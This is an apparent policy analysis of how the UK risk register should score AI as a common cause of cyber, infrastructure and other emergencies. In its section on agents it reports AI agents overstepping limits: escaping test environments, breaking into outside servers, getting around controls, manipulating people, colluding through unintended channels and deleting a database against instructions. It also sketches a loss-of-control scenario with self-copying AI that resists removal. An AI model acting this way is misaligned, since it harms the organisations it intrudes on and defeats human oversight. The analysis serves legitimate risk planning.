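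A common cause also makes one event evidence about the others. If the ten events are independent, a successful attack on a water company is no reason to change the other nine scores. In the second case, the attack raises the probability that the AI advance has arrived from 10% to 64%, and the chance of each other event in the same period from 5% to about 21%. The owners of the other nine entries should revise their estimates as soon as they hear of the attack.

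No real advance would help with all ten events equally, so the example is extreme in that respect. A model that finds software flaws would do little to help someone who can't grow a virus. But if only five of the ten events depended on the advance and the other five were independent, the chance of three or more events happening would still be about 3.1%.

### The warnings after Claude Mythos Preview

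In April 2026 a single AI model led to official warnings across the economy. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which later completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, the model was available only to selected users.

On 15 April two ministers wrote to business leaders in every sector. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models could now do some of the work that required their expertise. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent a warning to operators of essential services.

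Both letters relied on AISI's evaluation of Mythos, but they described it differently. The ministers wrote that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it. Ofcom wrote that AISI had found it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, though Ofcom also called this a clear escalation. If one risk owner read the ministers' letter and another read Ofcom's, they could reasonably choose quite different amplification factors for the same model. A single central estimate of the model's capabilities would avoid this and let risk owners concentrate on how much those capabilities mattered in their own sectors.

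The advance also affected every sector at the same pace. A security adviser quoted in IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026) cited AISI's estimate that AI's offensive cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. If that pace held for the two years a malicious risk assessment covers, capabilities would double six times, a 64-fold increase. The estimate measures capability, not attacks, so no risk owner should multiply a likelihood by 64. But any error in the estimate would affect every cyberattack entry at once.

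The three cyberattack entries that the government added to the register in July are in the same likelihood band, 5 to 25%. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of happening within two years. The chance of all three happening in that period would be 0.1% if they were independent, but 10% if a single development determined whether all three happened. The published scores are compatible with either figure and with anything in between.

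There is a case for caution about the size of the common effect. McGuinness told the National Resilience Committee that businesses were worried about tools such as Mythos partly because most had no access to them and couldn't judge the consequences. He expected a planned national review to find many "notional vulnerabilities", which exist in every phone and router. An attacker still has to want to exploit a flaw and get past the system's other protections. Those obstacles vary by sector, which weakens the link between the entries but doesn't remove it.

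### Weaknesses in cryptography

A second common cause became public in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

Few technologies are shared by as many entries in a risk register as cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things cryptography protects. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that relies on the same algorithm, whoever made it.

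US officials were more guarded than their UK counterpart in ruling out an immediate threat. On 2 December three US agencies wrote in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Read strictly, that leaves room for a narrow threat now or a widespread one later. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, as saying that the discovery was new and valid but that "there is no immediate threat". Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

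Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, on the day of the American statement, the National Security Agency still urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. This encryption, also called post-quantum cryptography, is meant to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics that doesn't have the newly found weaknesses. The two messages are consistent because replacing cryptography across a large organisation takes years.

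A risk owner could respond correctly to this news and still leave the score unchanged. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a 6% chance of happening. Suppose also that there is a 3% chance that someone will turn the weaknesses into a practical tool within two years, which would raise the attack's likelihood to 40%. The overall likelihood rises only to 7%, well inside the same band. If the owners of ten such entries all make this calculation, none of the ten scores changes, yet there is now a 3% chance that the tool will move all ten entries into the highest band together.

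Outsiders can't estimate that 3% with any confidence. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. But a mathematical weakness may be very expensive to exploit, and the published statements don't reveal the cost.

The NCSC still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. A two-year assessment made now ends in December 2028, so an owner can't assume the move will be complete by then. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Martin also reports Whitehouse's estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing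 anything. The change is a common cause that lowers the risk in many entries instead of raising it. It will help least where equipment is too old to update, as some water companies' equipment already is.

Secrecy is another reason to assess such a risk centrally. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms. A department that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell whether its own entries depend on them.

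### Counting one effect twice

An assessor who adds up the changes in every entry to estimate AI's total effect can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a register has one entry for a cyberattack on the power grid and another for a national power failure from any cause. Cyberattacks have a 2% chance of causing a failure and technical faults another 2%, so the entries are 2% and 4%. AI then doubles the likelihood of a successful cyberattack.

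| Entry | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on the grid | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Power failure from any cause | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Sum of the entries | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| Actual chance of a power failure | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

If two entries in a risk register each count AI's effect on the same power grid attack, adding them together shows twice the real increase in risk, even if both owners have done their work properly. The owner of a water entry might count the attack a third time by including water failures that begin with it, since the UK government warns in its 2026 guide that a national power outage would rapidly disrupt water, sewage, fuel and communications.

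As with a deliberately released pathogen, the solution is to count the likelihood once, in the entry for the event that starts the chain, and to use the other entries only for their emergency plans.

Double counting exaggerates the expected number of events. Ignoring a common cause leaves that number correct but understates the chance of several events happening at once. A register can easily contain both errors, and they don't cancel out. Correcting the power failure entry in this example would not show the chance of the grid, the police and a water company all being attacked in the same year.

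### What reviewers asked for

Reviewers criticised the UK's handling of connected risks before AI became a major part of the argument. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, concluded that the government's process "fails to account for interconnected or cascading risks". Its main example was Covid-19. The health department was responsible for pandemic planning, and one witness said that some other departments had done almost no planning for problems that everyone expected a pandemic to cause.

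The Cabinet Office had already asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 classified assessment. The academy made 13 recommendations in *Building resilience*. One was to assess chronic risks through a "separate but linked process". Another was to conduct a study across government of how risks, responses and capabilities depend on one another. The academy also warned that quantifying these connections would be very difficult.

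Its glossary distinguishes several kinds of connection. In a cascading risk, one event sets off further disruption, such as when a flood damages a substation and cuts off the power. In a compound risk, two events coincide and do more harm than they would separately. In an amplification relationship, one hazard makes others more likely. Amplification comes closest to a common cause, but an AI advance isn't a hazard in this sense, because it can make ten risks more likely without doing any damage itself. An assessor who looks only for links between emergencies could miss its effect.

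In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the Lords report. The Royal Academy of Engineering says officials adopted many of its recommendations for the 2021/22 assessment. The government now treats chronic risks separately, produced a Chronic Risks Analysis in 2025 and requires risk owners to show how chronic risks affect their entries, all of which follow the direction the academy proposed. The Cabinet Office has since asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for emergencies.

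Ed de Minckwitz, who helped write the government's 2022 resilience framework, made the same complaint about departments to the National Resilience Committee in July 2026. He said that they sometimes ignore the knock-on effects of a risk because another department owns it, and that they shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework".

### Trying the existing tools on the ten events

The UK now has four tools that might reveal the difference between the two cases in the example.

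The eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 register are probably variants of single risks rather than combinations of different emergencies, as the name suggests. On the UK government's published grid, five risks have lettered versions, such as the three for flooding from the sea, rivers and surface water, and the versions beyond the first for each risk add up to exactly eight. Such variants would describe one of the ten events in more detail but give no information about the chance of three happening together. A category for combinations is possible, since UKHSA's health assessment has "combined events" as one of its seven themes.

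The impact map in the Chronic Risks Analysis links AI to several other risks, so it can reveal a common cause. But it doesn't give the size of any link, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The map may also become outdated. The UK government calls the analysis a snapshot and promises a new one only by the end of this Parliament.

The same document includes a workshop method that gets closer. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that they notice unexpected connections, and write short scenarios about how these might combine. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks more frequent and severe, firms all try to hire more defenders, and there aren't enough skilled people. The common cause does extra damage here through a shortage that no single firm would have created. The government offers the method as advice to organisations but doesn't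 require risk owners to use it.

**Planning for common consequences.** The Hazards Forum urged the Lords to favour planning around consequences, arguing that listing every possible starting event is "increasingly futile" in complex systems. The argument is strong in the case of AI, whose effects are hard to predict. But planners also have to decide how much to stockpile, and that depends heavily on whether the events are independent or have a common cause. If the government can cope with two of the ten events in two years, it has a 1.2% chance of being overwhelmed when they are independent and a 6.8% chance when they have a common cause. It would have to be able to cope with five to bring the second figure down to about 1%. These figures assume that the events come close enough together to use up the same supplies, which is more likely if they have the same cause.

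The academy advised the government to give less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness. That makes sense for a single entry with a very uncertain score. But without some estimate of how likely events are to cluster, planners can't tell whether to prepare for two events or five.

**Whole-system exercises.** An exercise can show what happens when three emergencies occur together, including which supplies or specialists run out first. McGuinness praised CBEST, a scheme that tests banks until they fail, and said such testing was uncommon elsewhere. But participants don't always accept the premise. Lord Peach, a member of the committee, described a small war game in which people were so confident in their supply chains that the scenario had to be made "incredibly favourable to Russia" before they took the threat seriously.

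Exercises also help only if somebody acts on the results. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, led to a recommendation for a plan setting out which organisation would do what. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning found that the government hadn't properly carried out this recommendation before Covid-19, and that confused decision-making then hampered the response. And an exercise can't show how likely the three emergencies are to coincide.

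All four tools lack a shared assumption about AI. The Cabinet Office could supply one by describing two or three possible states of AI over the next two years and giving each a probability. Every owner would then estimate the likelihood of their event in each state. In the example, the advance would have a 10% chance, and each of the ten owners would give their event a 32% chance with it and 2% without it. Officials could calculate the 6.8% in a spreadsheet. They could also see which owners were counting the same attack, and whether each owner's estimates averaged out to the published score.

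The probability of the advance would be partly a guess, but a rough figure would still help. If it were 5% instead of 10%, the chance of three or more events would be 3.4%, still well above the roughly 0.5% for ten independent events with the same individual likelihoods. Departments could stay responsible for their own risks and emergency plans. McGuinness defended that arrangement by arguing that a single central body might leave the country "able to do one thing at once". That would be a serious weakness if several attacks came together.

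## Deciding whether a risk fits an existing scenario or needs its own

An amplification factor is only useful if the register has an entry to apply it to. The register has one for most attacks, but no exact match for an AI agent that cuts off a town's water. Under the Cabinet Office's rule, a risk needs its own scenario if it would have different impacts or require different planning. These criteria concern what happens once an emergency has begun, so an assessor who relies on them alone can overlook whether anyone would see the event coming or be able to prevent it.

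### A test of fit

An assessor can compare a new risk with the closest listed event by asking five questions.

- Cause: did the entry's owner count this cause when estimating the likelihood?
- Consequences: would people need the same help afterwards?
- Warning signs: would the people who watch for the listed event notice this one coming?
- Response: would the existing plan end the event, as well as help its victims?
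- Department: does the entry's owner have any power over whoever could prevent the event?

If every answer is yes, the risk belongs in the existing entry and the owner only has to adjust the score. If the entry lacks only the cause, the owner can add it to the likelihood estimate, as the owner of a power cut entry would after engineers found a fault in a common type of transformer. If only the consequences match, the entry covers relief, such as sending water tankers, but nobody would be watching for the event or have a plan to stop it.

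The table applies the test to five cases, one of which needs two rows. The answers are judgements, and an outside panel could reasonably change some of them.

| Case | Closest entry | Cause | Consequences | Warning signs | Response | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to attack a hospital | Cyberattack on health and care | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers hijack an AI tool | Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
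| A shared AI model stops working | Digital resilience failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shared AI model gives wrong answers | Digital resilience failure | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| An AI agent exceeds its authority | Cyberattack | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Developers lose control of a system | None | No | Partly | No | No | No |

### Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI tools

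The register already lists a cyberattack on the health and social care system. When a criminal writes ransomware with AI's help and locks a hospital's records, AI is purely an amplifier, because the attack is the event that the entry describes. Staff go back to paper, managers cancel operations, and ambulances take patients elsewhere.

The UK government appears to have had a case of this kind in November. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That evidence is a reason to reassess how likely another attack is, but it changes little about how the ministry's computers are restored. The case departs slightly from the existing cyberattack scenario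 only in its warning signs, which may appear first in an AI developer's records.

A less obvious way for AI to amplify an attack is for attackers to hijack an AI tool that the victim already uses. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

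If Segal is right, AI increased the target's vulnerability and did little for the attackers' capability. A risk owner already has to assess both, so existing practice covers the theft, and a similar attack on a major British bank would need no new kind of entry. But an owner who asks only what AI does for attackers would miss this risk. Staff looking for intruders may also miss the attack itself, since a hijacked tool can use permissions that the company gave it for legitimate work. The response plan also needs a list of which AI tools have access to what, so that someone can switch the right one off.

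### One model that fails in many places

The "digital resilience failure" entry, new in 2026, describes a mass outage with no attacker. Its position on the grid in the UK government's guide suggests a likelihood of 5 to 25% over five years and a significant impact, one level below catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine lists expected effects including the loss of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting.

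Suppose hospitals, banks and delivery companies all rely on one AI model, and a faulty update takes it offline. This would closely resemble the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was also caused by a faulty update. In both cases, everyone notices at once, and the supplier has to withdraw the update while its customers manage without the service. The owner of the existing outage scenario can add AI suppliers to it and raise its estimated likelihood as more organisations come to depend on them.

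Doing so requires knowing who depends on whom. A RUSI commentary argues that the UK still thinks of critical infrastructure mainly as utilities and physical assets, and that its inventories do not adequately capture the danger of failures at a few digital providers. It gives the example of React, a widely used programming toolkit, where a flaw can destabilise Cloudflare, whose services keep a large part of the internet running. An AI model used by many products could be a link in a similar chain of failures. *When digital systems fail*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), urges governments to recognise unintentional digital disruption as a core risk, as the UK's new entry does for outages.

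A model can also fail while still running. In a hypothetical case, 200 hospitals each use the same model to check 1,000 prescriptions a day, and an update makes it miss a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 prescriptions. Across the country, 20 patients a day receive the wrong prescription, or 600 a month. Each hospital has only one such case every ten days, which staff could easily put down to bad luck.

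A plan for an outage would not help, because no service has gone down. Someone would first have to pool reports from many hospitals and spot the pattern. Officials would then have to trace the affected patients, which is a very different job from restoring a computer system. The entry's owner could write a second version of the scenario, in which the shared system gives wrong results for a month before anyone notices.

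### Agents that exceed their authority

According to *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors to its government, an AI agent can do harm without an attacker by pursuing the intended goal incompetently or an unintended goal competently. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's critical database while its instructions forbade changes. On a national scale, such blunders would look much like other system failures. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers to finish its task looks more like a cyberattack and is harder to place in the register.

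Several AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers while looking for the answers to a security test, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. AISI also had an incident.

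In September, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's account in *Artificial intelligence update*. Operators had set each agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Agents then got around technical controls, reached systems they were not supposed to and, in some instances, tried to get people to do things the operators had not intended. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

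Narayan also gave reasons not to overreact. Every incident arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some test environments were faulty, some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and operators had told some models that they were in a simulation. He said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

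He added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards. The two statements are compatible because they are largely about different organisations. Whoever runs an agent controls the measures that keep it within its limits, while an organisation whose computers it enters may have followed every rule. A department that oversees hospitals can make them harder to break into, but it has no obvious power over an AI company whose agent enters a hospital's computers.

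The method for scoring malicious risks also fits these incidents badly, because it depends partly on attackers' intent and here nobody intends an attack. An owner who applies the method strictly will leave the incidents out, and one who includes them will use the wrong period. If serious break-ins by agents happened at a steady rate of 2% a year, the chance would be 3.9% over the two years used for attacks and 9.5% over the five years used for accidents, so the same hazard would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident.

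Criminal law has a similar difficulty. Good Ancestors points out that cybercrime offences may be hard to apply to AI agents because an agent can carry out the unlawful act when its user has no guilty mind. For example, a user in good faith can set a lawful goal, and the agent can gain unauthorised access while pursuing it. Police who treated the event as an ordinary cyberattack could spend time looking for a culprit who doesn't exist.

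### Losing control of a system

"Loss of control" has no agreed definition, and its score depends on which one is used. In its October announcement, the Cabinet Office described it as a risk in which autonomous AI systems "evade human oversight". By that definition, it arguably happened several times in the summer of 2026, so the likelihood is close to 100% and the impact so far is minor. Good Ancestors means a system that escapes human control by copying itself or repeatedly improving its own abilities. Nothing on that scale has happened, and the harm could exceed anything on the register.

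An assessor therefore has to write a scenario before asking for a percentage. One possibility is an AI system that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, keeps acquiring computing power, and interferes with attempts to remove it for several weeks. Some consequences would be familiar, such as disrupted payments or hospital systems, but officials would have no familiar way to end the event. They would have to find the copies, persuade cloud companies in several countries to shut down machines, and decide how much disruption to accept to cut the system off.

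No entry describes the warning signs either. They would probably appear first in a developer's tests or in minor incidents at companies that use AI agents, long before emergency services had anything to respond to. According to The Straits Times, AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Such a finding matters to the likelihood estimate but has no obvious place in the entries for water, health or power.

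Many of the people able to prevent such an event work outside the UK. Burnham proposes an international agreement, which he hopes to reach through the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he argues that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". An emergency planner would still need to know who acts when a company has failed to follow that principle.

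### The case that the register undercounts these risks

The register tends to spread a new cause across existing entries. Suppose misbehaving AI agents have a 3% chance of causing a national emergency within five years, split evenly among ten kinds of event, such as water failures, power cuts and disrupted payments. Each of the ten entries should rise by 0.3 percentage points, so an entry at 10% becomes 10.3%. Its score stays the same, and its owner has little reason to study agents. If the same cause had its own entry, it would score 3 and somebody would have to plan for it.

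This would happen even if all ten owners calculated correctly. In practice, some would leave out the 0.3 points because they had no attacker to assess or no past incident to cite, so the register would undercount the risk as well as spread it across separate entries.

An entry also brings an owner and, for the gravest risks, dedicated plans and oversight. According to the UK Government's update on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, the Cabinet Office has written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for taking over the response from the lead department. It also co-chairs boards for some of these risks, and the boards can refer problems to the National Security Council. Without an entry, officials have to create such arrangements separately for AI or improvise them during the emergency.

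An AI agent's involvement would matter most in the first hours of an incident. An existing plan can restore a water supply after an agent has shut it down, but the agent may shut it down again if it can still reach the controls. Someone needs the authority to disconnect the agent and needs to know what else will stop working as a result.

Harms that build up slowly pose a different problem because they don't start with an obvious emergency. The 600 wrong prescriptions in the earlier example begin without a dramatic event, and a gradual loss of the skills needed to run a hospital without AI has no identifiable start. The Chronic Risks Analysis can describe such harms but doesn't score them, and the register can score them only after they have become an emergency.

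The minister's February 2026 answer on loss of control does not resolve these concerns. Jarvis pointed to the science department's AI risk register, which he said covers the "full spectrum of AI risks", but he mentioned no likelihood, impact or response plan for loss of control. A hospital or local emergency planner using the national register would find none there either.

His answer also came five months before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since then, ministers have committed £115 million to two programmes, one of which will build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office is considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover loss of control, and how companies could report near misses. The complaint that nobody is planning for these events is therefore weaker now than it was in February.

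### The case against new entries

Those same measures are an argument for leaving the register unchanged, because ministers found the money and started planning without an entry. A new entry would also create work for its owner, who would have to write a scenario, gather evidence, defend the scores before outside panels and repeat the process at every update. Local planners, who already have 95 risks to consider, would have another.

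Adding an entry could also double-count AI failures that existing entries already cover. And a single vivid AI scenario could focus planners on the wrong event, as the influenza scenario did before Covid-19.

There is little evidence for any likelihood figure. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Faegre Drinker. If each of the three organisations affected corresponds to one run, the rate is about one in 47,000. Incident counts rarely come with the total number of runs, but it would be a mistake to apply this rate to ordinary use, because the tests were meant to push the models' hacking abilities and a setup error had given the models access to the internet. Companies also run far more agent tasks than Anthropic ran tests, so even a much lower rate could produce regular incidents, most of them trivial.

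Limited evidence hasn't kept other events off the register, which includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Both have better historical evidence behind them than loss of control, because there have been past pandemics and decades of nuclear near misses. Still, the register can show uncertainty, and a loss-of-control scenario with a likelihood range from under 0.2% to 5% would be more useful than no scenario.

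The argument from common consequences is more persuasive, because a hospital with backup power and paper procedures is also better prepared for a rogue agent. Such preparation works well when an event ends by itself or engineers can end it with familiar methods, but less well when the event continues until somebody finds and stops the system responsible.

On balance, an incident in which AI agents spread disruption across several organisations deserves its own scenario. It resembles the existing entries in its consequences but in little else. It has small-scale precedents, and the government has already said that such an incident could move faster than those it normally plans for. Extreme loss of control is harder to place. The science department could keep that risk in its own register for now, provided it writes a scenario, a range of likelihoods and a plan for the first day, and gives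 them to the owners of the entries that would be affected.

### Scoring AI threats by the UK method

In a 2025 Australian study, Good Ancestors asked 64 experts to score five AI threats directly, using a method based on the UK's. The experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm would be. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer.

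| Threat | Current measures are inadequate | Moderate or greater harm is at least 55% likely | Harm would include at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do their task unreliably | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Agents that act without authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of models with public weights | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Wider access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
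| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The charity summarised the results for a national security audience in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), which names access to dangerous capabilities as the experts' top priority. In this scenario, AI helps more people to build biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. The experts put its likelihood at 40 to 50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage a year if it happened. They thought loss of control was less likely, at 10 to 20%, but their median severity rating for it was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs.

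The study's top-ranked threat is an amplifier risk. A government that followed the UK's practice could cover it in the existing entries for biological attacks and cyberattacks, without adding a new entry. The study therefore supports part of the existing approach, even though its sponsors use it to argue that governments are neglecting AI.

Some of the study's figures are less alarming than they sound. "Moderate" harm begins at nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, and a single bad ransomware attack could cost that much. The severity labels also differ from the UK's. The study's "significant" level and the UK's "moderate" level both end at 200 deaths, so a British official who compared only the labels would overestimate the severity by one level.

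The study also assessed every threat over five years, whereas the UK would assess the misuse of dangerous capabilities over two. At a steady rate, a 40 to 50% chance over five years is an 18 to 24% chance over two, so the threat would fall in the 5 to 25% band instead of the highest one.

Five years is the right period for loss of control, and 10 to 20% falls in the same band as the UK's pandemic entry. But the experts' answers do not fully support the Strategist article's conclusion that the two risks are comparable in likelihood and consequence. The UK's percentage is the chance of a catastrophic pandemic, while the Australian percentage is the chance of an event that kills at least nine people or costs at least A$20 million. The experts rated severity in a separate question. If some of them rated the worst plausible outcome, the chance of a catastrophe is lower than 10 to 20%.

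The experts also disagreed widely. At least half put the likelihood of harm from loss of control at 20% or less, but almost one in five put it at 55% or more. A median, or a single score in a risk register, would not show that split.

Good Ancestors, which ran the study, helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, a campaign for AI legislation, and its submission reporting these results asked for an Australian AI Act. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) names Greg Sadler as the lead author and says the 64 respondents came from leading universities, law firms and AI laboratories. Their fields included cybersecurity, national security and law. That is a sensible mixture but not a random sample, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take part. Good Ancestors' interest in legislation doesn't make the answers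 wrong, but it is a reason for a government to repeat the exercise with its own panel. The charity has made that easier by offering its method and scenarios to regulators and security agencies.

Australia has no published national risk assessment that could include the scores. In December 2025, its government announced a new AI safety institute, one of the charity's recommendations, as part of a national plan covered in the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025).

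Experts surveyed later for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave even higher figures. Assuming business as usual, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Treating the 18 areas as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more, but this overstates what the experts believed because the areas surely overlap. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, with examples of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The software industry could lose that much in a bad year without any need for an emergency response, so a risk owner would need separate estimates for deaths and financial losses.

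### A separate chapter for AI

The United States has assessed AI as a separate risk alongside other catastrophes. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency to assess risks that could set back human civilisation worldwide. RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI.

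RAND gave AI a separate chapter but still described it partly as an amplifier that could worsen the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It also considered harms that the other five chapters would have missed. AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and people could lose the power to direct their own affairs. An assessor who started from familiar catastrophes and asked how AI changed each one would have had no reason to consider that loss of power.

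This design would create problems in a scored register. A pandemic that someone starts with AI's help belongs in two of RAND's chapters, so adding the chapters' likelihoods would count it twice. RAND could tolerate the overlap because its assessment is an analysis for policymakers, not a list of scenarios that each have a responsible department. The UK could adopt the useful part of this design by asking one team to write about AI as a whole and then decide which existing entry should cover each harm.

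### How far climate change is a precedent

Climate change is an older example than AI of a risk that governments handle mainly through its effects on other risks. In 2007 a panel of retired American generals and admirals, convened by the research organisation CNA, called it a "threat multiplier" because it would worsen existing instability. The UK treats both climate change and AI as chronic risks.

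Climate change fits existing scenarios far more easily, because most of its harms are already listed as events. A flood made worse by a warmer climate involves the same forecasters, rescue teams and responsible department as any other flood. The Cabinet Office records that officials issued a red heat warning in June 2026, when temperatures in Suffolk reached 37.3°C. They did not have to settle how much of the heat was due to climate change before deciding what to do.

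Owners of climate-related entries also have better numbers. The Environment Agency estimates that flooding threatens 6.3 million properties in England and that climate change could raise the total to 8 million by 2050, an increase of just over a quarter. Scientists can also run a climate model with and without the extra greenhouse gases to calculate how much more often a heatwave occurs because of them. Risk assessors can't make the same comparison for AI, because they can't rerun 2026 without it.

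The climate precedent therefore applies well to AI-assisted attacks but poorly to AI-specific risks. The closest climate equivalent to loss of control would be a collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep northern Europe mild, a new kind of event that governments could not prepare for by raising their scores for floods and heatwaves.

The register treats climate change as an amplifier, but climate change also has its own regular public assessment. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the UK government must report to Parliament every five years on the risks that climate change poses to the country. AI has no equivalent assessment, but the science department's AI risk register could serve the same purpose if the government published a version of it, though five years would be much too long between editions.

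## Checking earlier estimates against events and revising them

Any estimate of how much AI amplifies a risk goes out of date as AI changes. Checking old estimates against events shows how fast this happens and whether assessors tend to estimate too high or too low. Since 2023, the UK has published enough forecasts with dates attached for outsiders to attempt this check.

An auditor should copy the exact words of a forecast, convert them into a probability and a deadline, decide what would count as the event happening, and only then look up the outcome. Someone who looks up the outcome first can nearly always find a reading of a vague forecast that fits it.

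### The 2023 forecasts

The UK government's October 2023 assessment of generative AI contains six forecasts specific enough to check against events. Their deadline is ambiguous, because "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, and elsewhere the government gives its horizon as 18 months, which ended in April 2025. In the table, a forecast is borne out if the outcome the government considered more likely occurred.

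| Event | Probability given in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Unlikely (25 to 35%) | Borne out |
| Criminals create novel malware with it by 2025 | "Less likely" (no figure) | Untestable |
| Physical supply chains still impede sophisticated attacks | Almost certain (95 to 100%) | Borne out |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None | Untestable |
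| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely (10 to 20%) | Borne out |
| Synthetic media make up a large share of online content by 2026 | "Could" (no figure) | Untestable |

The evidence on hacking fairly clearly supports treating AI as an amplifier. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did most of the work, but people still chose the targets and stepped in at a few points. As of September 2026, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

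The malware forecast can't be tested as written because the government didn't say what the event was less likely than. The sentence before it lists crimes that AI would "highly likely" accelerate, such as scams and ransomware, so it may mean only that novel malware was less likely than those, which no outcome could contradict. If it means that criminals probably wouldn't create novel malware with AI, the evidence is mixed. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that attackers had begun using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" within the past year. But malware that uses AI while it runs isn't necessarily malware that AI invented, and the report covered government-backed hackers as well as criminals. The May 2026 issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first criminal use of an exploit for an unknown flaw that the group believed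 AI had helped to develop. This is stronger evidence, but it came after the forecast's deadline.

The forecast about supply chains could hardly have failed, because it would have held even if the obstacle had shrunk by nine tenths. No sophisticated AI-assisted physical attack came to light in the period. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, in fields including chemistry and biology, but neither model tests nor laboratory trials can show whether a person could buy a controlled material.

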